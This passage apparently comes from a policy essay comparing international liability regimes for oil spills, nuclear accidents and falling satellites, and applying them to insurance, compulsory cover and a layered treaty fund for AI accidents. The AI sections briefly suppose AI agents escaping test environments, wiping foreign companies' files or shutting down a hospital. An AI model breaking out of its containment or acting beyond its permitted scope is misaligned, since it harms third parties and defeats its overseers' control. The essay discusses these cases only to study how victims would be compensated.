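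The fund calculated that claimants in the Spanish case could receive 15.22% of what they were owed. Spain's government had already compensated many of them, so much of the shortfall fell on Spanish taxpayers.

The Spanish court held that the shipowner had lost the right to cap its liability, and that its insurer, the London P&I Club, owed up to $1 billion, the full value of the policy. The club, a mutual insurer run by shipowners, had paid only its treaty share of €22.8 million and has fought the ruling in the English courts.

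Spain and the fund also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had inspected the tanker and approved its condition. Spain lost in New York in 2012 because it could not show that the inspectors had been reckless. The fund sued in Bordeaux, where a court ruled in February 2025 that the claim had missed the treaty's six-year deadline. According to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025), the fund has appealed, arguing that the treaty does not govern claims against inspectors. More than 20 years after the spill, the courts have not settled how far channelling extends.

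A similar spill off Spain would now leave less of the damage uncompensated. The limits rose by half in 2003, and Spain belongs to the Supplementary Fund, so nearly $1 billion would be available. That would roughly cover the €885 million the court awarded for pollution damage. As of February 2026, no spill had been large enough to involve the Supplementary Fund (IOPC Funds, 2026).

### Nuclear power

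Western European states agreed the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents in 1960, and the Vienna Convention followed in 1963 for the rest of the world. Under both, a reactor's operator must pay for damage even if nobody proves it was at fault, and must carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Victims cannot sue anyone else, including the company that built the reactor. American manufacturers wanted that protection before they sold reactors in Europe.

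Victims of a nuclear accident ordinarily have to sue in the country where it happened. A Danish dairy farmer whose pastures were contaminated by a Swedish reactor would have to claim in Sweden. The rule lets one court divide a limited sum fairly among all the victims, and the other member states must enforce its judgments. But foreign victims lose the main convenience of the oil treaties, the ability to claim at home.

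The original Vienna Convention let states cap an operator's liability at as little as $5 million, at the gold value of the dollar in 1963. A 1997 revision raised the minimum cap to SDR 300 million, about $400 million, but some members have kept the old version. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, sets the minimum at €700 million. Most Paris members also belong to a companion treaty, under which the reactor's home state adds public money to bring the total to as much as €1.2 billion, and all the members together can raise it to €1.5 billion. Countries may set a higher cap than the treaties require, or no cap at all.

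The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also from 1997, is open to members of either treaty and to countries with similar laws, such as the United States. The reactor's home state must make SDR 300 million available. If the damage exceeds that, all members contribute to a shared fund, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Half of that fund is reserved for victims outside the reactor's country. The convention took effect in 2015, and its members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada, but China has joined none of these treaties.

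### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive dust over much of Europe. West German farmers destroyed vegetables, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from contaminated hills. In Sweden, reindeer meat was too radioactive to sell. None of the people who lost income had a claim under a treaty, because the Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention.

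The Soviet government paid foreign victims of the Chernobyl accident nothing, and argued that other countries had taken unnecessary precautions. Some governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but none brought a case. Sweden, West Germany and Britain paid their own herders and farmers, and the last British restrictions on sheep ended in 2012.

Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped the victims much. The Soviet Union could have capped liability at the $5 million minimum, and victims would have had to sue in a Soviet court. Only victims in other member states could have relied on the treaty, which had about ten members at the time. In 1988 states agreed a protocol that extends each of the two treaties to cover victims in countries that belong to the other. Ukraine joined the Vienna Convention in 1996 and Russia in 2005.

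The caps are still small compared with the cost of a major accident. Japan belonged to none of the treaties when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, and its own law set no limit on the operator's liability. The operator has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over a hundred times the revised Vienna minimum, with money the Japanese state made available.

Countries without reactors therefore have little reason to join, since their citizens would have to accept a cap on liability and sue in a foreign court while another country's industry benefited. Austria, which built a nuclear power station but never switched it on, has stayed out. Under a law in force since 1999, people who suffer nuclear damage in Austria can sue there, and the operator's liability has no cap. But an Austrian judgment would be hard to enforce in the reactor's home country.

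### Falling satellites

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) makes the launching state pay for damage, even when a private company launched the rocket. A launching state is any state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If a private rocket launched from Florida drops a fuel tank on a barn in Poland, the United States owes Poland compensation.

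Under the space liability treaty, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For a collision between two satellites, the claiming state must prove fault, because both owners chose to take part in the same risky activity. The treaty does not cap compensation, which must put victims in the position they would have been in without the accident.

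Only states can claim under the space liability treaty, and they do so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of learning who caused it. They don't have to go through the launching state's courts first. If negotiations don't settle the claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that. Otherwise they need only consider it in good faith.

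A farmer whose barn is destroyed can therefore rely on the government to claim compensation, or can sue in the launching state's courts instead. A launching state can pass some of the cost to its companies. The United States, for example, requires launch firms to carry insurance and, subject to approval by Congress, covers claims above the insured amount up to a further limit.

The only formal claim under the convention so far concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It fell out of orbit in January 1978 and scattered radioactive fragments across northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest.

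After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The protocol of April 1981, which UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* reproduces, calls this a "full and final settlement". The Soviet Union did not expressly accept liability. (UNOOSA is the UN's office for outer space.)

Canada received half its claim and about a fifth of its costs. Its legal position was weak on one point, because the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and the fragments had landed in nearly empty country. Canada argued that radioactive debris made the land unfit for use, which counts as damage to property, but the two governments settled before any commission could decide. The treaty still gave Canada more than West German farmers got after Chernobyl, because it made the Soviet Union liable without requiring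 Canada to show that Soviet engineers had been careless.

### The main regimes compared

| Regime | Who is liable | Must victims prove fault? | Cap | Who pays above the cap | Which court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil: 1992 conventions and Supplementary Fund | Registered owner of the tanker | No | SDR 4.51 million to SDR 89.77 million, depending on the ship's size | Companies that receive oil, up to a total of SDR 203 million, or SDR 750 million in Supplementary Fund states | The country where the damage occurred |
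| Nuclear: revised Paris Convention and its companion treaty | Operator of the reactor | No | At least €700 million | The reactor's home state, then all members, up to a total of €1.5 billion | The country where the accident happened |
| Nuclear: revised Vienna Convention | Operator of the reactor | No | At least SDR 300 million | Nobody, unless the state has joined another scheme | The country where the accident happened |
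| Nuclear: Convention on Supplementary Compensation | Operator of the reactor | No | National law sets it, but the home state must make SDR 300 million available | All members, through a shared fund | The country where the accident happened |
| Space: 1972 convention | Launching state | No on the ground, yes in space | None | Does not arise | Diplomacy, then a commission whose award binds only by agreement |

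### Treaties that never took effect

In 1993 the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature at Lugano on damage from activities dangerous to the environment. It covered dangerous substances, waste and genetically modified organisms, among other things. The operator would have been liable without proof of fault and with no cap on the amount. Victims could have sued where the damage occurred, where the activity took place or where the defendant lived.

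The 1993 Lugano Convention was generous to victims and needed only three ratifications to take effect. Nine states signed it but none ratified it, and Germany, France and Britain never signed. The treaty would have required governments to accept open-ended liability for a large part of their industry at once, without a limit that an insurer could price.

The Basel Protocol of 1999 would make exporters of hazardous waste strictly liable until the firm disposing of the waste takes possession of it. Developing countries, which receive much of the waste, also wanted a permanent compensation fund, but the industrial countries refused. The protocol needs 20 parties to take effect and has little more than half that number, few of them large exporters.

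People harmed by such waste still have to sue in an ordinary court. In 2006 contractors dumped waste from the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura, around Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire. About 30,000 residents sued in London, and in 2009 Trafigura settled for £30 million, or roughly £1,000 each, without admitting liability.

Even a treaty closely modelled on the oil system can take decades to come into effect. In 1996 states agreed a convention on ships carrying other hazardous and noxious substances, such as chemicals and liquefied gas, with a fund paid for by the companies that receive them. Governments found it too hard to track who received what, because chemicals arrive in many forms, including drums and containers, while oil arrives in bulk at a limited number of terminals. States revised the convention in 2010 to simplify the reporting. Four more states have promised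 to join in 2026, and the director of the IOPC Funds expects it to take effect in 2027, 31 years after the first version.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, which covers damage to biodiversity from living modified organisms, took effect in March 2018. If a modified fish escapes from a farm and threatens a native species, an official must identify the operator responsible and can order it to contain the damage and restore what it can. The protocol does not create an international fund, and it does not itself make operators strictly liable to private victims. Each country can meet its duties through its existing law and decide whether to set a financial cap or require insurance. A fisherman who lost his catch would have to rely on national law, much as he would without the protocol.

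### The 2006 principles

Meanwhile, the UN's International Law Commission was trying to write general rules for hazardous activities. In 1997 it split the subject in two and dealt first with the duty to prevent harm, on which it had made more progress. Pemmaraju reports that most governments that commented wanted it to finish the part on compensation as well, but Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic were among those that wanted to drop it.

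The commission completed that second part in 2006 as eight draft principles on the allocation of loss, which largely generalise from the oil and nuclear treaties. Under the principles, a state should ensure that victims of transboundary damage from hazardous activities on its territory get "prompt and adequate compensation". The operator, or another suitable party, should be liable without proof of fault, and should have to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the industry should set up a fund. If this money is not enough, the state should ensure that more is available.

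The state of origin should also warn other states at once and make sure somebody limits the damage. Foreign victims should have the same access to its courts and agencies as its own citizens. The principles allow conditions, limits and exceptions to liability, as long as these do not defeat the aim of compensating victims.

The commission deliberately used "should" throughout the principles. It wrote guidance rather than a draft treaty, partly because national laws differed so much. The UN General Assembly took note of the principles in 2006 and commended them to governments, but they do not bind states, and a victim cannot sue on them. A court might cite one as evidence of customary international law, but it would need to find that states follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. Few states require every hazardous industry to carry insurance that covers foreign victims, so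 the financial provisions would be hard to defend as custom, while the duty to warn has much more support.

### What the working treaties have in common

Liability treaties have worked when there were few operators. Thirteen mutual insurers cover about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage, according to the IOPC Funds, so negotiators could reach most of the industry through a small group. Nuclear power and spaceflight are also concentrated, with a few hundred power reactors and a small number of launch sites worldwide.

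The source of the harm was also easy to find. A reactor does not move, and laboratories can often match spilled oil to a particular tanker. Even in the *Gulfstream* case, where the owner remained unknown, a barge on the seabed showed where the oil had come from. The fund can pay only if the claimant shows that the oil came from a tanker of some kind.

The losses had to be at least partly insurable. Caps help because insurers can price a policy when they know the most they could lose. Tran notes that private insurance needs state backing for disasters such as reactor accidents, which is why the nuclear treaties rely on governments for the upper layers of money. Oil companies can cover most spills themselves because the cost comes to a few pence per tonne.

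Industry also wanted certainty. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, tanker owners and oil companies set up voluntary compensation schemes while governments were still ratifying the first treaties. When the Supplementary Fund looked likely to shift more of the cost to oil companies, shipowners promised in 2006 to repay half of whatever it paid out, and to repay the 1992 Fund up to SDR 20 million for a spill from a small tanker. They did so partly to discourage governments from reopening the treaties. The nuclear conventions gave reactor makers similar certainty by protecting them from lawsuits by victims. The Basel Protocol would only have added costs for the exporters it covered.

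The political pressure for these treaties usually came from a disaster. The *Torrey Canyon* spill led to the first oil treaties, and the *Prestige* disaster sped up agreement on the Supplementary Fund. Chernobyl led to the 1988 protocol and the nuclear revisions of the 1990s. States agreed the space treaty, however, before any satellite had done serious damage abroad. The two countries that launched the most rockets could each expect to suffer damage as well as cause it.

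The oil treaties apply whatever the ship's home country, which is perhaps their most useful feature. A fisherman can claim compensation if oil reaches the waters of a member state, even if the ship's flag state never joined. Members must also require proof of insurance from every tanker that uses their ports carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, wherever it is registered. An owner who wants to deliver that much oil to Rotterdam or Singapore therefore has to buy insurance. The nuclear treaties have no equivalent, because a reactor stays in one country and doesn't need access to foreign ports. If that country has not joined, as the Soviet Union had not, its neighbours get nothing from the treaties, even if they have joined.

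## Would insurance or a treaty for AI accidents pay victims?

Insurance would pay some victims of AI accidents, but the policies that expressly cover AI pay at most about $50 million, and many insurers are removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies. A treaty fund could pay much more and could compensate victims who never find out whose system harmed them, but no government appears to have proposed one.

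### What insurers cover in 2026

A victim's own insurance policy pays without anyone having to prove fault, but a company's liability policy pays what the company legally owes. A victim abroad therefore usually gets nothing from the company's policy until the company settles or loses in court.

Most insurance policies do not mention AI, so they cover it by default. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimated that such policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. This default coverage helps victims while it lasts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

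Insurers are now excluding some AI risks from liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest one removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that narrower versions apply only to claims such as defamation, or only to a company's products and finished work.

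The forms define generative AI as a system that learned from data and can create content or responses, including code. The agent that burst the pipes in Leipzig would probably fit that definition. If its developer's insurer had added the broadest exclusion, the scalded residents could have collected only from the developer and its subsidiary. It is less clear whether the definition covers Lyons's example of a camera system that approves thousands of defective parts. The manufacturer would argue that sorting parts creates nothing, while the insurer would say that each approval is a "response".

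Trout and colleagues report that three American insurers have filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The number of customers who receive them will be clear only after a round of renewals. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The market has no clear standard yet (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

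Some insurers sell AI policies that cover risks such as false chatbot answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. A $50 million limit would easily have been enough to pay for the wiki's clean-up or the Leipzig flood, but it is less than 2% of a $3 billion loss.

California does not let insurers pay for a policyholder's wilful acts. A victim who sues under hacking laws and proves that a developer knowingly let its agents break into computers may therefore win the case but give the insurer a reason not to pay. OpenAI could pay such a judgment itself, but a start-up might not be able to.

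### Merck and the war exclusion

When the NotPetya malware hit the drug maker Merck in 2017, the company had "all risks" property insurance with limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed losses of about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023), well above the usual public estimate of $870 million.

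The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that both sides had known for years that states carry out cyberattacks, yet the insurers had left the exclusion's wording almost unchanged, so Merck could reasonably expect it to mean traditional warfare. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), when eight insurers were still contesting $699,475,000. In *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*, Sams (2023) quotes the appeal judges as saying the exclusion could apply only if they "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer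 limit".

The appeal ruling in Merck's case against its insurers was the first on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). New Jersey's highest court never reviewed the ruling because the last insurers settled just before the hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The settlement came six and a half years after the attack.

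An insurer that wants to avoid a new kind of loss therefore has to exclude it explicitly. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. The exclusion typically applies when a state uses a computer system to disrupt or destroy information in another state. If a government laboratory's AI agents escaped and wiped a foreign company's files, the company's insurer might invoke this exclusion. The company could answer that the laboratory was testing the agents, not using them to disrupt anybody.

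### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance works because accidents usually happen separately. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million, it can expect about ten claims a year and will see more than 20 less than once every 500 years on average. With about $20 million in reserve, it can therefore pay every claim in nearly every year.

If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes from one year with $1 billion of claims and 99 years with none. If investors want 5% a year for leaving money in reserve, each customer's premium rises from about $11,000 to $60,000, before the insurer's other costs.

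Real customers fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. They also note that each company offers several models that fail in different ways, and that most software firms keep a rival's model as a backup. No shared fault has yet caused a major loss.

For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion removes cover for the accidents most likely to harm people in many countries at once. It will also be hard to apply, because without good logs nobody can tell whether the model failed or the customer set it up badly.

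Insurers and victims may also dispute how many accidents there were. In the example of the dosing tool that injured patients in Paris, Nairobi and São Paulo, a policy that covers up to $10 million per event would pay at most $10 million if the faulty update counted as one event, but up to $30 million if each hospital's overdoses counted separately. Insurers fought a similar dispute, worth billions of dollars, over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

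### Should AI companies have to buy cover?

A company without insurance may have no money left to pay victims after a serious accident. Most countries make drivers buy insurance for this reason. In November 2025 the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the *Financial Times* that governments should force AI companies to buy insurance like that of nuclear operators. The European Parliament's 2020 draft law, which was never adopted, would have required insurance for high-risk systems, though it capped compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million.

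Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a financial reason to inspect AI developers. In 1894 American insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment because the new wiring was causing fires. Its mark became, in practice, a condition of getting insurance. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a hacking test until an engineer had confirmed that the test was sealed off. A London insurer could demand this of a developer in California without any treaty.

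The main objection to insuring AI accidents is that nobody knows what to charge. AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, while fire insurers have decades of them. Old AI claims also soon become outdated, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months. Trout and colleagues reply that nuclear insurers were rating reactors accurately by the 1970s with very little accident data, because they sent engineers to inspect the sites. They propose testing each AI system and basing the premium partly on the results.

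That answers part of the objection. Tests can estimate how often an agent ignores an instruction, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the next escape will cost €4,500 or €1 billion. Reactors also change slowly. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that certifies AI agents for insurers, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

If a law required $500 million of cover today, companies would need ten times what the largest AI insurance policy offers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that the leading AI companies own an insurer together. Each company would pay for the others' accidents, so they would have reason to set standards and review one another's incidents. American nuclear plants already have a mutual insurer of this kind. An AI insurer would have few members, so it would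 spread the risk less, and those members are close rivals who might not want to show each other their mistakes.

### Strict liability, channelling and a common fund

Insurance pays third parties only when somebody is liable, so most proposals would also change the liability rules. Tran expects a workable system to combine strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and help from states, but deliberately does not design one.

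Strict liability, with all claims channelled to one party, would make claims as simple as under the oil treaties, but the drafters would have to choose that party. A nuclear operator is a large company in charge of its own site, whereas the firm that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. Tran thinks finding the right party may be nearly impossible.

A simple rule could cover many cases: the developer is liable when the model runs on machines it controls, and otherwise whoever runs the model is liable. A developer can spread the cost over all its customers. The rule would let a careless customer escape the victims' claims. Germany and Austria raised this objection when states drafted the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents. But the developer could still sue that customer afterwards.

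A common fund would pay when the liable party cannot. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a scheme under Covax, the programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, gave people with serious side effects a lump sum without making them prove fault. Tran notes that it could reach people even where courts were weak. A similar fund would spare the patient in Nairobi a lawsuit abroad. But vaccines protected everybody, while AI companies mainly earn profits for their owners, so public money is harder to justify for an AI fund. Paying for the fund with a levy on the industry would avoid most of that problem.

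### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who would treat advanced AI development like blasting, is more concerned with disasters too large for any company to pay for. A developer has little financial reason to worry about a trillion-dollar accident, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, note that scholars disagree about whether larger punitive awards would do more good than harm.

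Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $100 million. If it also has a one in ten chance of first causing a small accident that reveals this risk, a court could award $1 billion for the small accident. The developer's expected payment would then be $100 million, equal to the expected cost of the larger accident.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages is a clever way to charge for a risk that ordinary damages miss, but a jury would have to guess both probabilities. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, although judges may consider the harm that could have occurred. Weil would allow the awards even when nobody was malicious or reckless, and most American states would have to change their law to permit that. The money would go to whoever suffered the near miss,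 so other victims would get nothing unless the law sent part of it to a fund.

### A state behind the insurers

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could probably absorb a catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars, but not one costing hundreds of billions. They propose that governments cover the excess, as the US does for nuclear power. For a nuclear accident, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry as a whole covers about another $13 billion. The government is expected to deal with anything beyond that.

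The best argument for agreeing on government help in advance is the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers stopped covering terrorism, banks would not lend without cover, and construction projects halted until the US government stepped in. Governments will probably have to help after an AI disaster too. If they promise that help beforehand, they can demand safety measures and payments in return, but promising it for nothing encourages companies to take risks. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism scheme, which they call a straight subsidy, has had that effect.

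### A layered fund at work

Suppose a treaty combining these ideas is in force in 2030. A company runs an AI agent that manages appointments for clinics in 40 countries, and a faulty update makes the agent delete the clinics' records. The proven losses come to $3 billion. The operator's compulsory insurance pays $500 million, a pool funded by the AI industry pays $1 billion, and the member states pay another $1 billion. Victims receive $2.5 billion, or 83% of their losses, so a clinic that lost $60,000 gets $50,000.

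If the agent ran on a model anyone can download, on a server rented under a false name, there would be no operator to pay the first $500 million. Victims' compensation would then depend on the rules the treaty's drafters set for the pool.

| Situation | Operator | Industry pool | States | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator known and insured | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | 83% |
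| No operator found, and the pool pays only its own share | Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion | 67% |
| No operator found, and the pool pays the operator's share too | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 83% |
| No operator found, and the pool excludes downloadable models | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion | 33% |

Developers that keep their models on their own servers would object to paying for accidents with models that others give away. Basing the levy on computing power instead of on models would address this, much as the oil funds charge the companies that receive oil and not the owner of the ship that spilled it. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on a rented server would then contribute through the rent. Trout and colleagues cite a projection of $400 billion a year in spending on AI infrastructure. A levy of 25 cents per $1,000 of that spending would raise $100 million a year, enough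 to fill the $1 billion pool in ten years.

The fund would pay losses of up to $2.5 billion in full, but it would cover a smaller share in a catastrophe. If deleting the records had caused $30 billion in losses, victims would get about 8% of that.

### Objections to a fund

*A cap on liability makes risky development cheaper.* If a wealthy developer carelessly caused the $3 billion loss, it could owe all of it under ordinary negligence law. With liability capped at $500 million, victims, states and competitors would bear the rest. The drafters could lift the cap for recklessness, as the oil treaties do, but the cap would still protect developers that were merely careless. It would be better to have no cap. The fund would pay victims quickly and then recover its money from a developer that had been careless. Germany made its nuclear operators liable without limit while requiring €2.5 billion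 of cover, so unlimited liability can be combined with compulsory cover. The drawback is that developers would have less reason to support the treaty, since a cap is much of what persuades an industry to do so.

Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on a treaty difficult. Without them, a treaty could still bind their companies if its members required proof of insurance from everyone who sells AI services on their markets, as ports do with tankers. American and Chinese companies that wanted European customers would have to comply. The rule would not cover free downloads or companies that sell nothing in member countries. Also, if the two countries would have provided 60% of the states' share, only $400 million of it would be left, and the clinics' recovery would fall from 83% to 63%.

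*Harm from AI is harder to measure than harm from an oil spill.* Tran foresees disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and some possible harms, such as biased decisions or damage to a culture, have no obvious price. The treaty could list what it covers, such as injury, damaged property, the cost of restoring data and proven loss of trade. But such a list would leave out the slow, scattered harm that one faulty model can do in many countries.

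It would still be difficult to separate accidents from attacks. Nobody can prove that an agent's actions were unintended if its operator can't be found. If the fund required proof of an accident, it would turn away many victims of real accidents. If it paid for every attack that involved AI, criminals could empty it with one attack on the scale of NotPetya. A reasonable compromise would be to presume an accident unless there was evidence, such as a ransom demand, that a person was directing the agent.

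*Poorer states would bear losses caused by an industry based mostly elsewhere.* A country that required its firms to buy as much cover as nuclear operators carry might have no insurer able to sell it. If the treaty made local deployers liable, a small company in Nairobi would pay for a fault that engineers in California had introduced. The treaty should therefore make the developer liable where it controls the model, and set each state's contribution by the computing capacity on its territory, so that Kenya would pay very little. The treaty could also reserve part of the money for victims outside the operator's home country, as is already done for nuclear accidents. Rich states would be paying mostly for victims in other countries, and might agree only if they feared that foreign AI would one day harm their own citizens.

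### What governments have proposed

As of December 2026, public discussion of liability for AI is mostly about national and EU law. In October, the centrist parties that support European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive in an interview (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). New EU rules could help victims sue, but would not by themselves create an international fund.

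Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal work on AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*. Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser, and Beatrice Walton is the lawyer who proposed extending the Trail Smelter duty to cyberattacks. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither is tasked with compensating anyone.

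The closest thing to a treaty on remedies is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Article 14 requires each party to provide "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI systems. People must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision.

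Article 14 of the convention requires a remedy only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do, so it adds little to them. The convention contains no provisions on strict liability, compulsory insurance or a fund. Its full rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them, while each state decides how to deal with other private companies.

The convention treats testing more sensibly than the EU's AI Act, exempting research on systems not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights. An escaped agent that shut down a hospital would probably fall within its scope, and a state that had ratified it would have to give the patients a way to complain. Any compensation would still have to come from the developer, an insurer or the state under that country's own law.
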